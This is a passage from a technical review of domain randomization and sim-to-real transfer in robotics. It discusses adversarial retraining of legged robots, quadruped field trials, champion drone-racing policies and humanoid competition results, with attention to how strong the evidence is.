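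The improvement carried over to the physical robot. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained controller and allowed it to introduce orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The adversary failed to topple the robot in simulation or in reality, even when an operator also pushed the robot. The retrained robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller quickly lost it. Neither surface was part of the attack, so some of the robustness extended beyond the conditions the adversary created. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 meters per second on each of four terrains. However, the evidence on the physical robot consists of individual demonstrations without trial counts.

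Retraining can also fix one weakness and leave another. In a simulated example, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a controller with random pushes only from the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing from one side. After retraining, the controller resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against pushes from the other side. A second round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides. Each adversary tended to settle on one way of attacking, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness. They also left the competition controller's 208 terrain-height readings out of the attack, although errors in such readings are a plausible cause of falls.

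Goel and colleagues retrained their policies on individual bad shapes. In simulation, this raised the success rate on the retraining shape by up to 60 percentage points without reducing success on the original object. On the real arm, it restored success to as much as 90 percent. Both figures are for the shape used in retraining, so they don't show whether the policy would also do better with a different bad shape.

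## Robots in field use and competition

Field trials and competitions expose robots to conditions that researchers don't control. Several policies trained with randomization have performed very well in these settings, but they have rarely been compared there with policies that differ only in how they were trained.

### Quadrupeds on natural terrain

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal whose only sensor inputs are measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. Two generations of the robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water without further training. In one round of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, the controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure. The simulator contained only rigid ground, so the robots'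 success on mud and snow shows that a policy can handle some physics its simulator does not reproduce.

The whole recipe has seven parts:

1. A small neural network, trained separately for each generation of robot, predicts how the real joint motors respond to commands.
2. The simulator generates random hills, steps and stairs. A search procedure favors terrain on which the current policy makes adequate progress 50 to 90 percent of the time.
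3. The simulator randomizes the friction under the feet, with an average of 0.7 on most terrain and 0.3 on slippery hills. It also pushes on the robot's body and adds noise to the sensor readings.
4. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning, with the true terrain shape, friction and contact forces as inputs. This takes about 12 hours on a desktop computer.
5. A student policy learns to copy the teacher from the last two seconds of joint and body measurements, which takes about four more hours.
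6. Both policies adjust a built-in stepping motion, so they don't have to discover walking from nothing.
7. The reward favors speed in the commanded direction and penalizes collisions, jerky foot movements and high torque.

Lee and colleagues write that accurate motor models and randomization "were not sufficient" for rough terrain. They tested three of the other ingredients in simulation by removing them, training each version five times. A policy trained without a teacher could neither walk on a slope nor climb a step. Shortening the memory or drawing the terrain uniformly at random also lowered performance. Every version kept the randomized friction and forces, so these tests show what the other ingredients add to randomization, but not how much randomization itself contributes.

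One test suggests how the random forces may have helped. The researchers strapped on a 10 kg payload, almost 23 percent of the robot's weight, which training had never included. The robot still climbed steps up to 13.4 cm high. A separate network that decoded the policy's memory estimated a downward force on the body, which fits the argument that extra weight in the torso acts like a push on the torso. However, the decoder was trained to output forces and could not output a change in mass, so its estimate doesn't prove that the policy treated the payload as a force.

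The field tests compared the learned controller with a conventional one on the same robot. On moss, the learned controller averaged 0.45 meters per second and the conventional one 0.20. The conventional controller also often failed in vegetation. The two controllers have almost nothing in common, so the gap shows the value of the whole learning approach rather than any one part of it.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of the ground built from laser scanners or depth cameras. Their ANYmal hiked a 2.2 km mountain loop with 120 meters of climbing in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It never fell, and people stepped in only to reattach one of its shoes and change batteries. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, four robots with this controller covered more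 than 1,700 meters without a fall.

The researchers randomized the masses of the robot's body and legs, applied random forces and torques, occasionally made the ground slippery, and added random errors to the terrain map. The map was about as accurate as usual in 60 percent of the student policy's training episodes, badly shifted in 30 percent, and useless in 10 percent. When the researchers covered the real robot's sensors, it bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and kept climbing. It also kept walking in snow, where cameras either return no data or register the top of the snow as the ground.

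Randomization did not solve every transfer problem. The first simulated stairs had slightly sloping risers, and the policy learned to exploit them, which hurt its performance on real stairs. The researchers fixed this by building the simulated stairs from boxes with vertical faces.

The record of no falls is impressive but is weak evidence about rare events. If falls happen independently at a constant rate, 3.9 km without one rules out only rates above about one fall every 1.3 km, at 95 percent confidence. The record also covers only the situations the robot encountered. In simulation, Shi and colleagues' adversary toppled a robot running a controller from the team that won the Challenge. Miki and colleagues warn that at a cliff edge or stepping stones the robot may treat hidden ground as continuous, step off and fall. It also cannot free a leg stuck in a narrow hole.

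Quadrupeds have become much faster since Miki and colleagues' robot, which walked at 1.2 meters per second. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single policy that crosses stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches, with momentary speeds of up to 6 meters per second when the robot drops from a height.

### Champion-level drones, with and without randomized dynamics

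The drone Swift, the best-known success in drone racing, was trained without randomizing its dynamics. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds for three laps against 17.96 for the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

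Swift's training began in a single simulator. The researchers then flew the policy for about 50 seconds on the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's exact position. From this recording they built one model of the simulator's errors in the drone's acceleration and another of the drone's errors in estimating its own position, then trained the policy further with both. The second model randomly draws a different plausible pattern of drift each time. Swift therefore trained on randomized sensor errors, but their distribution was fitted to real flights.

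Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained on randomized dynamics and observations. When the simulator had realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors, the randomized policy could not complete a lap, while Swift always could. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real data. When they gave every method the same model of sensor errors, the others improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. That second test used idealized dynamics, so it doesn't show how randomizing the dynamics compares with fitting a model of them.

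Swift's method needs access to the track and a way to measure the drone's true position. The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled this out by supplying the drones and banning external tracking. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) won the race with the heavily randomized policies described in *MonoRace*. They trained most of their networks with nearly every physical parameter varying by 40 percent or more in either direction. The fastest network completed two laps in 16.56 seconds, ahead of three world-champion pilots, and the drones reached 100 km/h.

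The drone's most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and the researchers attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. Faster networks were less reliable on the real track, but in simulation every network finished about 90 percent of its flights. The simulator therefore predicted crashes poorly, although it predicted lap times well. The researchers blame errors in the drone's vision-based position estimates, which the simulator did not model accurately. A network won the final against a human pilot, although the results list no finishing time for either side.

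During the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the model's by more than 30 percent, but the drone kept flying. Bahnam and colleagues take this as evidence that excessive randomization is powerful. But that network had trained with most parameters varying by 45 or 50 percent, so some of these forces may have been within its training conditions.

### How much of a racing result comes from randomization

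Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race several opponents at once. Their recipe combines more techniques than Swift's:

- **Simulator:** an accurate model of the drone that incorporates real flight data, plus a rough model of the air that each drone pushes down onto those below it.
- **Randomized dynamics:** thrust, torque, drag and inertia vary by 10 percent in either direction and mass by 5 percent, with a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds before commands take effect.
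- **Randomized starts and observations:** the drone's starting position, speed and tilt vary. Its measurements are noisy, and its view of an opponent sometimes drops out.
- **Opponents:** with probability 75 percent they are earlier versions of the same policy. Otherwise they come from a pool of 20 fixed policies, some of which ignore other drones.
- **Curriculum:** at first the opponents are invisible and cannot collide with the learner, and the gates are twice their real size.
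- **Reward:** the drone earns reward for progress and race position and loses some for spinning fast or flying close to others. A collision usually ends the episode.
- **Network:** a policy with memory, and an input stage that accepts any number of opponents. Training takes 200 million simulated steps, or about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

On the real track, 42 motion-capture cameras gave each drone the positions and speeds of all its competitors. The human opponent, the five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper, flew using a video feed. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each side completed before a crash, with the number of entries in brackets. Each drone in a race counts as one entry.

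| Race | Learned policy | Human champion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13) | 100% (10) |
| Two or three learned drones | 100% (15) | – |
| Four learned drones | 91% (12) | – |
| One learned drone and the human | 100% (5) | 53% (5) |
| Three learned drones and the human | 92% (12) | 58% (4) |

The drones flew at up to 22 meters per second. In one of the four races in the last row, two learned drones collided, which let the human finish second, but otherwise the learned drones were ahead of him in every race. A handful of races against one pilot is too few to generalize to all champions. Flying alone, he was nearly as fast as the policy, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds against the policy's 5.10 when each crossed the first gate at speed.

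Randomization's contribution to this result is unknown, because Geles and colleagues never trained a comparison policy without randomized dynamics. They did train policies without varied opponents, without the special input stage and without the airflow model. In simulated races with one to eight drones, policies trained against varied opponents crashed 23 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for policies trained alone.

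Other evidence is mixed. The real drones weighed 220 grams, give or take 3, and the simulator was already accurate, so randomization had little error to compensate for. However, the racing quadcopters in *One Net to Rule Them All* failed to pass through the gates when trained without randomization. Swift flew a track with the same layout without randomized dynamics, but it used 50 seconds of real flight data to correct its simulator, whereas the 2026 policies had no fine-tuning on real data. Swift's drone was also almost four times as heavy.

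It might not make sense to give randomization a single percentage of the credit. If a drone flies only with both an accurate simulator and randomization, removing either one makes it crash, so each would get 100 percent of the credit. A direct test would repeat the training with every dynamics randomization range set to zero, then fly the resulting policy. This would take about a day of computing and a few flights, and might break some drones.

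### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Walking humanoids have made the largest recent gains. *HuMBLE* (2026), whose robots include Atlas, randomizes link masses, centers of mass, joint friction and joint calibration errors for zero-shot transfer. The choice of parameters depends on the robot, and Atlas was trained with randomized joint friction because its ankle linkage sticks before it moves. The teacher policy encounters rough ground only after the midpoint of training, because it first has to learn a natural style of movement.

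Several projects report long unbroken walks by policies that transferred zero-shot. In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid crossed 1.3 km of stairs, platforms and grassy slopes in 40 minutes without a misstep. It also walked on perforated grids, a slippery trolley and movable pallets, none of which had appeared in training. *SOLO* (2026) describes a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route and a nonstop climb of more than 100 stairs.

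A single long walk is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts came before it. A robot that completes a route 30 percent of the time has about a 66 percent chance of at least one perfect run in three tries, and researchers naturally publish the perfect run. *RPL* (2026) is more informative because it gives a failure rate. Its humanoid completed a course with slopes, stairs and stepping stones in 6 of 10 runs, with any misstep counted as a failure. With ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports a four-minute walk over staircases without a fall, and also shows a robot slipping on the edge of a stair and falling.

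Comparisons between systems can worsen selection bias. *TAGA* (2026) ranks humanoids by the hardest terrain each one has reportedly crossed, such as the widest gap. More attempts can only raise this maximum, however often the robot falls, so it gives no information about worst-case performance.

Public competitions reduce this problem, because every entrant starts at a set time in front of an audience. In the 2025 Beijing half-marathon, only six of the 21 humanoids that started finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours. A year later the winner, Flash, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record (Yan, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*). At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds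 (ABC News, 2026, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*). *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (Yicai Global, 2026) describes the falls and mishaps at the same event.

Race times also depend on motors, batteries and cooling, so they are weak evidence about any training method. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) quotes an engineer behind the winner of a 400-meter race. The robot's designers had planned a human-style arm swing, but training by reward in simulation produced a run with the hands held near the face, which puts less load on the shoulder joints. The engineer said that rapid arm swings overheat those joints, and that in a half-marathon the hips are the concern. Heat builds up during a race, but the usual form of randomization keeps each parameter fixed for an episode,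 so a policy may train with both weak and strong motors without ever training with motors that weaken as it runs.
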